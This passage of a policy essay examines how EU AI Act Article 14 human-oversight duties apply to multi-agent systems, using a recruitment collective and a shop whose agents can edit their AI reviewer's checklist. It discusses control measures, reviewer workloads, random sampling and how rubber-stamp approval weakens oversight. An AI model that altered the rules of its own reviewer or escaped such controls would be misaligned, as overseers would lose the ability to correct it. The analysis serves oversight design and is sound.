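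The best argument for giving the agent some legal credit comes from a different part of Article 14, which allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system. *Recital 73*, a passage of the Act's preamble on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, says these should include, where appropriate, operational constraints that the system itself can't override. A binding AI reviewer might count as such a constraint if no agent could change its rules. The shop's reviewer wouldn't count, because the agents can edit its checklist. Since the Commission's draft treats linked agents as one system, protecting the rules from the other agents would probably not be enough if the reviewer could still change them itself. Even a well-protected reviewer would be only one of the measures that help people oversee the system.

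Article 14 also requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, its "level of autonomy" and the context. It doesn't define levels of autonomy, so L1 to L5 have no legal force under it. A provider with a reliable AI reviewer could argue that the risk is lower and that people need to check fewer cases, but the provider would still need a human overseer.

The recruiter can let the agents decide most applications without approving each decision, but must be able to overrule any decision. If the software shows the recruiter only the five disputes, with no way to open and reverse the other 995 decisions, the collective probably fails this requirement despite its L4 rating. An L5 system has a more obvious problem because its user has only an off switch. But someone else might be able to reverse its decisions, so a rater has to check the decision map.

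*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) suggests checking, among other things, whether a person can take control at any time and whether the system records its decisions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) advises providers to start with a full inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects. A decision map covers part of this inventory, but someone would have to add the data flows and the people affected.

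The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, has its own duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company couldn't meet this duty by making an AI reviewer the overseer, or by giving the job to a junior employee who isn't allowed to overrule the system.

#### The two-person check

Article 14 has a stricter rule for *remote biometric identification*, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

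One person and an AI reviewer wouldn't satisfy this rule, however accurate the AI was. An agent could still help by finding clearer images or pointing out differences between two faces. But if both people read only the same agent's summary, it is doubtful that they have verified the match separately.

#### When the rules apply

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two dates for the high-risk rules, including Article 14:

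- 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment and remote biometric identification;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The EU postponed the deadlines to these dates in July 2026. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. A recruitment collective therefore has no duty under Article 14 yet, but anyone designing one now should probably plan for it.

### Keeping oversight manageable

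*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* has no legal force, but it covers how people can oversee many agents in more detail than Article 14 does. It defines oversight as keeping agents' activity visible enough for the people responsible to interpret it and intervene. Oversight can fail because there is too much to review, or because the reasons for a decision are spread across so many agents that nobody can follow them.

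The framework suggests a maximum number of reviews per person to keep the workload manageable. If there are too many reviews for the staff to stay within that limit, the organisation should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Suppose the shop's agents make 1,000 changes a week, 200 of which affect payments, and the owner wants a person to read all 200. If each reviewer has time for 60 a week, the shop needs four reviewers. With only one, it has to slow the agents to 300 changes a week, of which 60 affect payments.

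The framework also lets automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions so people can concentrate on actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have a large effect. It recommends leaving some decisions to people anyway, so they keep the skills to judge the agents' work.

Agents should pass work to one another in a standard form that records the task, the sender and the relevant context, so that their decisions are easier to follow. An organisation can test how easy they are to follow by asking reviewers to reconstruct how a finished piece of work was done, then measuring their accuracy and the time they take. This test is useful alongside planted errors, because a reviewer might spot a fault but not know which agent caused it.

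When a system spans several organisations, no organisation can apply some of these controls alone. The framework calls for someone identifiable to answer for each agent. The shop's owner can stop the shop's buying agent but not a supplier's selling agent, and a certificate for the shop's agents couldn't change that. The two companies would have to agree in advance on who can halt a joint transaction and what records they will share.

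### Should the law require a human?

The main argument for requiring a human overseer is that someone should be answerable when a system causes harm. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how responsibility for agents is spread across the companies that build, supply and use them, and treats human oversight as central to this problem. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* reads Article 14 as leaving ultimate responsibility with human operators. The requirement also gives investigators something specific to check. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says that if a system causes harm, it will matter how far the overseer followed the provider's instructions.

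A legal requirement to keep someone with the authority to reverse the agents' decisions could also benefit the people those decisions affect. For example, an applicant whom recruitment agents wrongly reject would have a better chance of getting the decision changed. Without the requirement, a company trying to save money might not keep anyone in that position.

The main objection is that the law may lead people to approve actions without reading them. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that agents may act faster than people can review, and may present their work so confidently that people trust it too readily. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14 assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents in practice. Adding more people may not help much. Two people as careless as the testers in Anthropic's experiment would together stop only about 25 percent of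 dangerous commands if their mistakes were unrelated.

Careless approval can also undermine accountability, which is the reason for requiring a human. If a recruiter has four seconds to approve each rejection, the company can blame the recruiter for decisions that no one controls. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that the human in the loop needs a real role.

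The objection is strongest against a rule that a person must approve every action, which Article 14 doesn't impose outside the two-person check. It is weaker against a rule that a person must be able to understand the system, reverse its decisions and stop it. A company can meet that requirement while agents do most of the reviewing, if it gives the person enough time and authority.

In the recruitment collective, the recruiter could set the selection criteria, approve any change to the reviewer's rules and handle complaints from applicants. With five hours a week for reading and five minutes per application, the recruiter could also decide the five disputes and check 55 of the 900 rejections at random. If 5 percent of the rejections were wrong, the sample would include at least one wrong rejection about 94 percent of the time. The recruiter would have a good chance of noticing the problem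 and could order a review of the rest before anyone sent the rejection letters.

If an AI reviewer made fewer mistakes than any recruiter, people who mainly want to prevent errors could reasonably ask for the law to let it take over, but those who think a human should answer for decisions about other people's lives would still object, however many errors it caught.
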